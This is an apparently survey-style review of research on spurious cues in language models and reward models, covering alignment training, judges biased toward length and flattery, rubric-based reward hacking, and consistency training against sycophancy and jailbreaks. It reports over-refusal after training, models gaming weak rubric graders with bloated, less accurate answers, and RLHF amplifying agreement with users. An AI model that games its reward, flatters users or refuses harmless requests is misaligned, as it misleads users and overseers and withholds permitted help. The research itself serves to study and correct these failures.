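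In the chat tests, documents about good AIs helped, but documents with the opposite message helped about as much. Without that comparison, the results would have looked like evidence that the model had learned good values. OpenAI suggests that either set may just have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model. Similarly, Shrestha and colleagues found that image hints pointing to irrelevant regions worked as well as hints pointing to relevant ones.

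The conflict with Anthropic's results is smaller than it looks. OpenAI's documents were fictional scenarios and didn't teach a detailed set of principles. The researchers also didn't follow them with demonstrations of good behaviour, which Li and colleagues found important. The missing demonstrations can't explain the whole conflict, since Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail even when only general chat training followed. Blackmail was also the only chat test on which OpenAI's good-AI documents clearly beat the bad-AI ones, so results on that test may overstate how widely documents work.

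### Rewarding the behaviour

Another OpenAI team got broad improvement without any special documents beforehand. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, generated realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier really exists. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good answer, but the model in training received only a reward based on them.

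These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement-learning data. The researchers compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on standard data alone, using 53 tests that weren't part of the training. The tests covered deception, cheating on code and sycophancy, among other things. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

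Two further experiments tested how far the improvement spread. A model whose special conversations were all about health improved on 17 of 19 tests, most of them unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Another model, trained without the health or science conversations, still improved on health tests.

To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. This produced no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, while the original reward produced significant gains on seven. So the model needed a reward for handling ethically difficult conversations well, and exposure to them wasn't enough. The cause of the effect is less clear in the advice ablations and the OpenAI documents experiment.

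Training also made the model refuse more often, with refusals rising from 1.5% to 2.7% of everyday requests and from 13.2% to 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests. When the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It was also less affected by a prompt asking for bad medical advice, which lowered its average score on five health tests from 0.46 to 0.34, while the comparison model's fell from 0.40 to 0.14.

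This is good evidence that a model can learn behaviour that transfers widely without first studying a constitution or imitating written reasons. It is weaker evidence that principles are unnecessary, because the criteria behind the rewards were written principles in another form, and one of the rewarded traits was being open about one's own reasoning. Jagadeesh and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the tests may depend on the same tendency towards honesty. A model that becomes generally more honest may keep using a cue if it doesn't recognise that doing so is a mistake.

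### Choosing examples for a set of values

Developers are relying more on general values even though these questions remain open. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the company's public description of how its models should behave. The Spec now has five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent, honesty and reducing harm. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

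Publishing these values doesn't train a model to follow them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. The company is exploring training methods to help models learn it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. The restaurant data have the same weakness, because in most reviews either the exclamation mark or the content is enough to predict the right label. An example can teach a model how to weigh honesty against a user's wishes only if the two call for different answers.

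## Which approach works on reward models that favour length or flattery?

Developers often train a language model against a judge, which may be a reward model or a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. If the judge relies on an unwanted cue, the model being trained can learn to produce that cue.

### Why a cue matters more in a judge

A classifier that gives slight weight to exclamation marks gets some unclear reviews wrong, but the reviews don't change in response to its errors. A language model trained against a reward model, however, learns to produce answers with more of whatever the reward model overrates.

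Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward model that has learned from people's choices between answers. Ideally, the trained model gives answer y with probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(t·r(y)),

where π₀ is the probability before training, r is the reward and t is how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

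Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and the judge scores every agreeing answer one point higher than every correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^t. With t = 1 the model agrees 54% of the time, and with t = 3 it agrees 90% of the time.

The judge's average scores can be misleading. Suppose instead that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining one scores 5. Agreeing answers now average 0.5, which seems to suggest that agreement should fall. It does fall slightly, to 29%, with t = 0.1, but it rises to 71% with t = 1 because the few very high scores outweigh the rest.

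The same thing happens without training when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If one answer in ten is flattering and the judge always ranks flattering answers first, the top-ranked of 16 answers will be flattering 81% of the time. A model that never flatters avoids this problem because it gives the judge no flattering answers to select.

### Adding the cue to the worse answer

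Reward models can pick up such cues from people's choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 training pairs from a collection behind many open reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The researchers tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites and differed mainly in the feature. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the sycophantic version began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

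For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Skew is how often a judge prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the majority of people. Prompted language models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

To correct four reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones.

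| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 (12.6% to 17.3%) |

On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. General accuracy hardly changed. But the method did little to reduce the bias towards length, and it left the reward models further from people's judgements on sycophancy.

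Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Unlike the prompted judges, these reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and they chose lists about as often. Training lowered both rates. A developer might want a judge that chooses flattering answers less often than people do, so the sycophancy result is not clearly a failure. The result for structure is harder to excuse, because people often had good reason to prefer the list.

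The new pairs are likely to cause overcorrection because the feature always appears in the worse answer. If a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one answer is a list, and the list wins 655 times, adding 310 pairs in which the list loses makes lists uninformative. Adding 1,000 such pairs instead makes the list lose in 1,345 of 2,000 pairs, so lists become a sign of a bad answer. To avoid this, the developer could stop when wins and losses are equal, or add pairs in which the list is the better answer.

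Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, used a similar method for 12 biases, including length and sycophancy. They had GPT-4o write plausible but wrong answers that displayed a given cue, and trained judges to rank these below the good answer. They measured the share of a judge's correct choices that became wrong when the cue was made to favour the worse answer. For a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, this share fell from 33.3% with ordinary training to 12.2% with the added examples and a changed loss function. Adding the examples alone reduced it to 14.4%, so most of the improvement came from the data.

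The results also show a sign of overcorrection. With ordinary training, adding cues to the worse answers lowered the reward model's accuracy from 77.0% to 56.9%. After the new training, its accuracy was 75.5% on the original pairs and 80.5% with the cues. This increase suggests that the model had learned to count the cue against an answer. Testing it with the cue in the better answer would reveal this problem, which can't be detected from the share of correct choices that become wrong.

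### Changing one quality at a time

Both of these methods require a list of unwanted cues. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which instead starts from the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. A language model lists these qualities, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one at a time. Each rewrite is the reward-model version of a label-flipping edit.

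Take the question "Why does bread rise?" and the answer "Yeast feeds on sugar and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps." To lower only the accuracy, the language model replaces "carbon dioxide" with "oxygen". The original is the better answer, so if Δ is its score minus the score of the rewrite, the loss is

−log σ(Δ).

The loss is 0.80 when the reward model slightly prefers the false version (Δ = −0.2) and 0.13 when it prefers the true version by two points. The two versions are almost identical in length and style, so the reward model has to learn the difference in content.

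Other rewrites are less clean. A more thorough answer, for example, is usually longer too. Crome therefore also uses neutral pairs, which place the same two answers under an unrelated question, such as "How do I renew a passport?" Neither answer is any use here, so the pair counts as a tie, with the loss

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The training loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two answers' scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. If the reward model scores the longer of two answers about bread higher as advice about passports, training reduces the difference, although nobody has identified length as a cue.

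A reward model could also fit the neutral pairs by giving any two irrelevant answers the same score, while still favouring length among relevant ones. The experiments suggest that training on neutral pairs does more than this, because Crome did better with every type the researchers tried than with none, including on a test that paraphrases answers or adds irrelevant text.

Crome raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. An earlier data-augmentation method, RRM, reached 82.5%. Most of Crome's gain over RRM came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.1%, and reasoning questions, where it rose from 87.3% to 94.4%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the overall gain over RRM was only 1.1 points, and Crome did worse on difficult chat questions.

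Crome also beat the other methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of surface change in the robustness test, but its accuracy there was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a 21.5% drop for RRM. Its advantage seems to come more from better overall judgment than from much lower sensitivity to surface features. Neither benchmark isolates length or flattery, so we can't tell from these gains how much of either preference remains.

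### Warning the judge

A developer using a prompted judge can describe the cue and ask the judge to ignore it. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between such an instruction and training data, using Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B as judges.

The first method warned the judge about a specific bias before showing it the answers. The second used a separate critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to detect four biases, including length and position bias. When the critic found a bias, the judge received its analysis and decided again. The training data therefore changed the advice the judge received but not the judge's weights. In the third method, the judge wrote the critique itself.

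The table averages the results for the three judges. The position figures show how often the verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places, and the other figures show accuracy.

| Bias | No correction | Warning | Trained critic | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (critic trained on it) | 88.5% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| Position (critic trained on it) | 83.7% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 85.9% |
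| Invented citations | 67.0% | 82.7% | 73.5% | 77.5% |
| Confident wording | 94.7% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 97.3% |
| Formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 92.5% | 97.1% |

The warning made almost no difference to length bias, while the critic removed more than half of the errors. The warning worked best on invented citations, which the critic hadn't trained on. The critic made the judges slightly worse on the other two biases it hadn't trained on. It also made them less consistent on position, even though it had trained on that bias, so having examples of a bias didn't guarantee an improvement.

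Self-critique was the most reliable method, and it needed no training data. It helped most when the prompt named the bias. For Claude, naming length as a possible bias raised accuracy from 94.0% to 98.6%, while asking about "any systematic bias" raised it only to 94.8%. Giving the critic a list of all seven biases in the study worked almost as well as naming the right one, so a developer with a good list doesn't need to know which bias applies.

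Claude initially misjudged 106 cases with invented citations. The warning corrected 62 of them and self-critique corrected 28. Claude's critiques typically identified the citation as made up and the claim as false, but still described the judgement as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

Like the share of correct choices that become wrong, these accuracy figures don't show whether a judge rejects good answers that contain the cue. In the three new tests, the cue was always in the wrong answer and had been removed from the right one, so a judge that distrusted every citation would score perfectly. Yin and colleagues didn't test whether the warned judges still gave credit for real citations. Their seven biases also didn't include agreement with the user.

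The order of the answers is easier to deal with than their length, because the developer can change it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the judge to disregard order, but also suggests judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts differ. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compared correction strategies on five models, found that swapping the order significantly worsened the results of three of them on a set of deliberately misleading answers. The best strategy improved Claude's results on another benchmark by 11.5 points, but GPT-4o showed no significant gain there.

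### Reward models that read principles and rubrics

*SALMON* (2023) uses a reward model that reads written principles along with the answer it scores. When the model in training finds an unintended way to earn a high score, the developer has to notice it, but can then add a principle against it without collecting new human judgements.

Many newer systems use a separate list of criteria, called a rubric, for each question. A language model acts as grader and checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share. If all the weights are positive, it is

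R = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i,

where w_i is the weight of criterion i, and s_i is 1 if the grader thinks the answer meets it and 0 if not. This gives the developer more control than asking for overall quality. It also gives the model in training a list of things to satisfy.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three more capable models checked the results. With the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the model increasingly received credit for criteria its answers didn't meet. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. Often a criterion required two things and the grader accepted an answer with only one, or it required a specific claim and the grader accepted an answer that was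 merely on the same topic.

The strong grader, gpt-oss-120b, kept this share between 15% and 21% in medicine. But an accurate grader still applies the rubric it is given. After a model was trained with this grader, judges using the rubric preferred its answer to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions, while judges from the same panel who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

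Judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. Its answers had become much longer and contained more false claims.

A likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, while only 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. Listing facts that an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be bloated or misleading. A model trained on such a rubric can therefore become long-winded even though no criterion rewards length and the grader is not biased towards it. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for this explanation is correlational.

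Adding up points for separate criteria also lets an answer make up for failing an important one by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this problem. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives five points for the correct dose and one point for each of five routine items, such as advice to see a doctor. An answer with the wrong dose and all five routine items earns half the available points, as much as an answer that gives only the right dose. Grouping criteria so that an answer must meet all of them to earn any credit prevents this.

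*Eat Your Precision* (2026) targets the padding. It splits an answer into units and measures precision, the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and the rubric score. With equal weights, an answer that meets 90% of the rubric but has a precision of 40% gets 0.55, while one with 80% on both gets 0.80. The rubric alone would have ranked the padded answer higher. However, this method moves part of the problem to the model that decides which units are necessary.

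Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so the model can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training.

### Penalising the link between cue and score

A developer who can measure a cue can directly penalise a reward model when its scores depend on that cue, without writing counterexamples or instructions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, group training answers by the cue, for example into bands of length. They add a penalty to the loss when the distribution of the reward model's scores differs between groups.

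One test of the penalty used a planted form of flattery. Each user tentatively suggested the right answer to a question. In 80% of the training pairs the preferred reply opened with "Yes, you are right.", and in the other 20% the rejected reply did. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled replies for 92.7% of test questions. The penalty reduced this share to 62.6%. A version of the penalty that compared preferred replies only with other preferred replies, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones, reduced it to 19.8%.

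The difference makes sense because replies with the phrase were better on average in the training data. An accurate reward model has to give them higher average scores, so a penalty that compares all replies works against accuracy. Comparing only replies of the same standing avoids this conflict.

The separate comparison wasn't always better, though. When Wang and colleagues trained models on film reviews in which a topic such as music was associated with positive labels, the separate comparison lowered accuracy on reviews mentioning music from 74.0% to 55.7%, while the overall comparison raised it to 88.4%. A fixed phrase is also much easier to measure than flattery in general.

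Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that forcing the scores to match can erase real differences in quality between groups. Their method uses a small helper network to predict, from the reward model's internal activity, how the two answers differ in the cue, such as which is longer. The reward model is trained to make that activity less informative about the cue while keeping it useful for predicting people's choices. They report that this reduces bias for length, format and sycophancy.

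### What an internal edit fixes

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent, and tried to correct their biases without further training. They edited the models' internals in nearly the same way that Karvonen and Marks did against hiring bias. For example, they removed the direction that separates verbose answers from concise ones. The results varied greatly by bias.

| Bias | Before the edit | Effect of the edit |
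|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones penalised them | Reduced in both directions |
| Dislike of hedging | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer expressed doubt | Reduced in all five |
| Position | Present in all five | Clearly reduced in three |
| Agreement with a wrong user | 24% to 63% of cases | No reduction without a cost elsewhere |

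Fein and colleagues also found that rewards varied with how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1. They group this bias with sycophancy as too complex for a simple edit.

Earlier corrections had left the newer reward models with a bias towards short answers. Their developers had trained them on data selected to avoid a preference for verbosity, and on maths problems they often preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one. The edit narrowed the gap whether a model favoured long or short answers. It also worked on a general benchmark, where the older model's correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 and its average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

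The edit also helped when the reward models chose among 64 answers to the same maths question, which is closer to how developers use them. The average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007 in absolute value, and the share of correct choices rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model got right without a hint, and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The best reward model still preferred answers that agreed with the user in 24% of cases, and a recent one did so in 58%. Removing the direction associated with agreement couldn't reduce this without making the reward model worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right.

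Flattery is harder to correct than length because a judge can assess an answer's content while ignoring its length, but can't determine whether agreement is a fault without working out whether the user is right. Shapira and colleagues propose a more limited remedy that reduces the reward for agreement just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. This doesn't remove the judge's preference for agreement or the sycophancy the model already had.

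## Does removing one cue protect against cues not trained on?

Correcting a reward model's preference for length can leave its preference for flattery untouched. A developer can't write a separate correction for every possible cue, so it matters how far each correction spreads. Suppose a model has learned to ignore exclamation marks in restaurant reviews. This could carry over in three ways:

- To new tasks, if the model also ignores exclamation marks in hotel reviews.
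- To new forms of the cue, if it also ignores "!!!" or an exclamation mark in the middle of a review.
- To different cues, if it also ignores a mention of the patio, which happens to go with good reviews in the training data.

Counterexamples to one cue give a model little reason to ignore other cues. Suppose a mention of the patio agrees with the label in 900 of the 1,000 reviews. The developer adds a copy of each review that differs only in whether it has an exclamation mark. The exclamation mark now agrees with the label in half of the 2,000 reviews, but the patio mention still agrees in 1,800, or 90%.

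Removing the mark's link to the label can increase the model's reliance on the patio. In Joshi and He's linear model, if the content, the mark and the patio are equally strong evidence, each gets a weight of 1/4. After the edits remove the mark's link to the label, the content and the patio each get 1/3. Edits that flip the label avoid this increase if the editors leave the patio in, but they can also teach the model to ignore good evidence that the editors left unchanged.

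A model might still learn a broader rule from the edited reviews, such as "ignore whatever isn't about the meal", especially if it already represents that distinction. An instruction can state the broad rule directly, but the model then has to recognise that the patio falls under it. Si and colleagues' results on word overlap suggest that models can fail to do this even for a single cue.

### The same cue in new tasks

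Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tried to teach models that a user's opinion has no bearing on whether a claim is true. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented professor agreed or disagreed with the claim regardless of whether it was true, and the training answer depended only on whether it was true.

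Before training Flan-PaLM, the researchers removed claims that the model got wrong when the prompt contained no opinion. If a model can't judge a claim, the training answers are effectively random to it, and it may learn to answer at random whenever a user gives an opinion. The 62-billion-parameter version behaved erratically without this filter.

One test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user said they were correct. After training, the larger models rejected nearly all of them in both cases, although the training data contained no mathematics. On questions without a right answer, such as political ones, the trained models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often than before.

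The correction therefore spread to new tasks, but the tests give less evidence about new forms of the cue. The user in the sums test was also a professor who stated agreement in nearly the same words as in training. Every sum was false, so a model that had learned to disagree with everything would have passed. Wei and colleagues couldn't test this with true sums because the models didn't reliably recognise those as true even when the user gave no opinion. The smallest model instead accepted every false sum after training.

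### From one cue to eight others

This method needs claims with known answers. Consistency training doesn't, because it trains a model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it would have responded without one. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a version called BCT and applied it to GPT-3.5:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, with step-by-step reasoning in half of the cases.
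2. The researchers add a cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is (B)", choosing the option at random.
3. They fine-tune the model to give its original response to the new prompt.

Each pair works like a cue-changing edit, except that the model's own answer replaces the label. Choosing the option named by the cue at random matters because, if the cue always named a wrong option, the model could learn to avoid whichever option it named.

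The researchers used 10,000 such pairs and an equal number of ordinary instructions. All the cues were suggestions from the user, but they included 64 paraphrases and a negated version, and they appeared in several positions in the prompt. The test questions came from datasets that weren't in the training data.

The table shows how many percentage points more often a model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of answers, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model had the same amount of further training on its own answers, without cues.

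| Cue | Original | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrongly labelled example in the prompt | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square that marked right answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Outcome of a bet, when the question is about its odds | 34 | 33 | 25 |
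| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% on new tasks, and the effect of the untrained cues by 37% on average. The control, which was further training without any cue, accounts for about five of the 16 points in that average reduction.

Varying the suggestion's wording in training made a large difference. With only one version, the average reduction on untrained cues was 20%, not far above the control's 12%. A model that sees only one sentence can learn to ignore that specific sentence, so training on many suggestions is more likely to teach it what they have in common.

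GPT-3.5 seems to have learned something like "ignore hints about the answer", which is broader than the trained cue but much narrower than "ignore everything irrelevant". The training helped least with flawed arguments and the order of answers. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the model copies an argument's flawed steps, and because the order of answers adds no text to ignore. The training also didn't make answers more consistent when the researchers paraphrased the questions.

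The experiment had no baseline that used only an instruction to correct the cue, but two of the test prompts already included such an instruction. The prompt with a wrongly labelled example included an instruction to ignore incorrect labels, and the prompt with an inserted answer included one not to anchor on that answer. These cues still shifted the original GPT-3.5's answers by 36 and 33 points. The instructions weren't enough, and we can't tell how much they helped because no version left them out. Training on a different cue reduced the remaining effect to 10 and 25 points.

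Learning to disregard hints also made the model less accurate on tasks where it had to go along with an apparent mistake by the user, such as copying a sentence with its errors. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control.

### Matching the model's internal activity

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that trains on activations instead of answers. This method, ACT, minimises the average over layers and words of

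‖h(cued prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

where h is the activation of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model. The average covers only the words at the end that the two prompts share.

Copying the clean activations directly into Gemma 2 2B while it read the cued prompt raised the share of questions on which it resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training with ACT raised the share to only 64%, so the model learned less than half of the improvement that copying produced.

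On the larger Gemma 3 27B, ACT raised resistance from 67.8% to 80.1%, and BCT raised it to 79.5%. Accuracy on ordinary questions also rose slightly. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, including on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. DPO trained the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the cued one.

| Training | Resists a wrong suggestion | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
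|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 3.5% | 63.8% |

The harmless requests in the last column resemble jailbreaks in style. BCT almost eliminated successful jailbreaks on this test, but the model began refusing about a quarter of these requests. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless examples to the training data would help, much as near-scope prompts do in C3PO.

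The researchers trained separate models against suggestions and jailbreaks, so the results don't show whether training against one helps a model resist the other. Because the jailbreak tests mixed familiar and new disguises, they don't isolate transfer to new ones either. The researchers also didn't compare this training with an instruction in the prompt.

### What changes when the cue moves

A method from 2026 puts fewer constraints on the answer. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) sample many answers to each question with and without the cue, and use reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option equally often in both cases. If p is the rate with the cue and p₀ the rate without it, an answer gets the reward

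−(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the answer chooses the suggested option and 0 if it doesn't. With rates of 40% and 5%, choosing the suggested option earns −0.21 and choosing another earns 0.14. Once the rates match, every answer earns zero. The method is called RMCT.

They trained two models to resist an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on five other cues. With Llama 3.1 8B, BCT and RMCT reduced the average effect of those cues about equally. With GPT OSS 20B, only RMCT reduced it. BCT had worked better than RMCT on the trained cue, but it made this model significantly more likely to stick to a wrong answer inserted earlier in the conversation. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, BCT had reduced the effect of such inserted answers. Success against one cue is therefore weak evidence of success against another, and training against one cue can increase the effect of others.

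In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested BCT, ACT, RMCT and a method that matches attention patterns. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 questions for each method, always placing the user's suggestion before the question. All four methods reduced the effect of the suggestion more than they reduced the effect of five other cues.

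RMCT transferred best to the other cues, but much of its lead on Gemma came from the model's tendency to answer D, which it chose on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that favours D will often appear to resist hints towards A, B or C. On Llama, RMCT kept a clear lead after the researchers allowed for such preferences.

The correction carried over well to new wordings of the suggestion but often not to new positions in the prompt. When the suggestion came before the answer options, its effect fell about as much for unfamiliar wordings as for familiar ones. When it came at the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the effect on either model, and BCT made Llama follow wrong suggestions more than before. How well RMCT worked on Llama depended much less on position.

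Some suggestions influenced the original model more when they came after the options, so Gupta and colleagues compared only those it had followed about equally often in both positions. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the effect when the suggestion came before the options, but only 17% when it came after. Testing a correction only with the cue in its training position would not reveal this difference.

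The models also didn't learn to judge whether a hint was right. The researchers took questions that a model answered wrongly on its own and gave it either a correct hint or a wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of both kinds by about the same amount.

This follows from the training objective, which a model satisfies best by ignoring every hint. Ignoring hints is reasonable here because they contain no evidence, but the model may also ignore a user who corrects a real mistake. To learn the difference, a model would need examples in which the user gives a good reason and the right response is to change the answer.

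### Cues that nobody has named

All these corrections start with a cue that someone has noticed. The model is protected against other cues only if it learns a broad enough rule. Training on general principles has improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but it hasn't yet been shown to teach such a rule. Without one, developers have to find each cue before they can correct for it.

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions can reveal unknown cues, using image classifiers in which they had planted a cue. In one case, they put a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children before puberty, so that a network estimating bone age could use the tag. Other networks learned to use a striped pattern or a blurred background.

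A network counted as relying on a cue if adding the cue to images from other classes changed more than 85% of its predictions to the class associated with that cue. It counted as normal if this figure was below 10% for every cue.

On tagged X-rays, the attribution maps of the network that used the tag highlighted it. Across four attribution methods, their similarity to a map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But a normal network's maps also resembled the tag-only map, with similarities from 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it.

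Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where the methods have no tag to highlight. For three of the four methods, the flawed network's maps differed considerably from a normal network's on these images. But this difference is little help to a developer who has only the flawed network, and it doesn't point to a tag. The methods worked poorly for the blurred background even when it was present.

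Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted cue was 4 without explanations and 3 with them, so people became more doubtful but didn't reject it.

Warning people about possible cues lowered the median to 2 for only one type of explanation, which measures how much a user-chosen concept affects the prediction. This type can't find a cue nobody has thought to test.

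### Searching for cues automatically

*UNMASK* starts from the data and uses the model only to check what it finds. The numbers below are for the MNLI inference data.

1. A language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code, from training examples without their labels. This produced 625 candidates.
2. Another language model checks that the code matches the description, faulty code gets rewritten or dropped, and the pipeline merges near-duplicates. This left 172.
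3. A statistical test looks for patterns that predict a label in one part of the data, then repeats the test on a separate part. The pipeline kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.
4. The next test uses natural counterexamples to each pattern. The classifier has to choose the pattern's usual label more often on these than it does when the pattern is absent. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
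5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the right label. The code from the first step confirms the removal, and another language model checks the meaning. A pattern counts as confirmed if the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label.

The edits confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For both classifiers, these included word overlap, which made a prediction of entailment more likely, and negation, which made contradiction more likely. Removing the broadest form of overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points.

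The one pattern that failed the test for both classifiers had the strongest link to a label of all ten. It paired a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. The researchers take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't mean a model uses it. But removing the pattern still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing negation did. The pattern appears in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

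The same lines of code can then sort the training data into groups for a correction. In the most successful version for MNLI, a small model first predicts the label from the cues alone, and the main classifier learns what those predictions leave unexplained. Training also gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. BERT's accuracy rose by 12.6 points to 65.0% on HANS, the test for reliance on word overlap, and stayed at about 80% on SNLI, an ordinary inference dataset. Accuracy improved where one of the discovered cues had been misleading the classifier.

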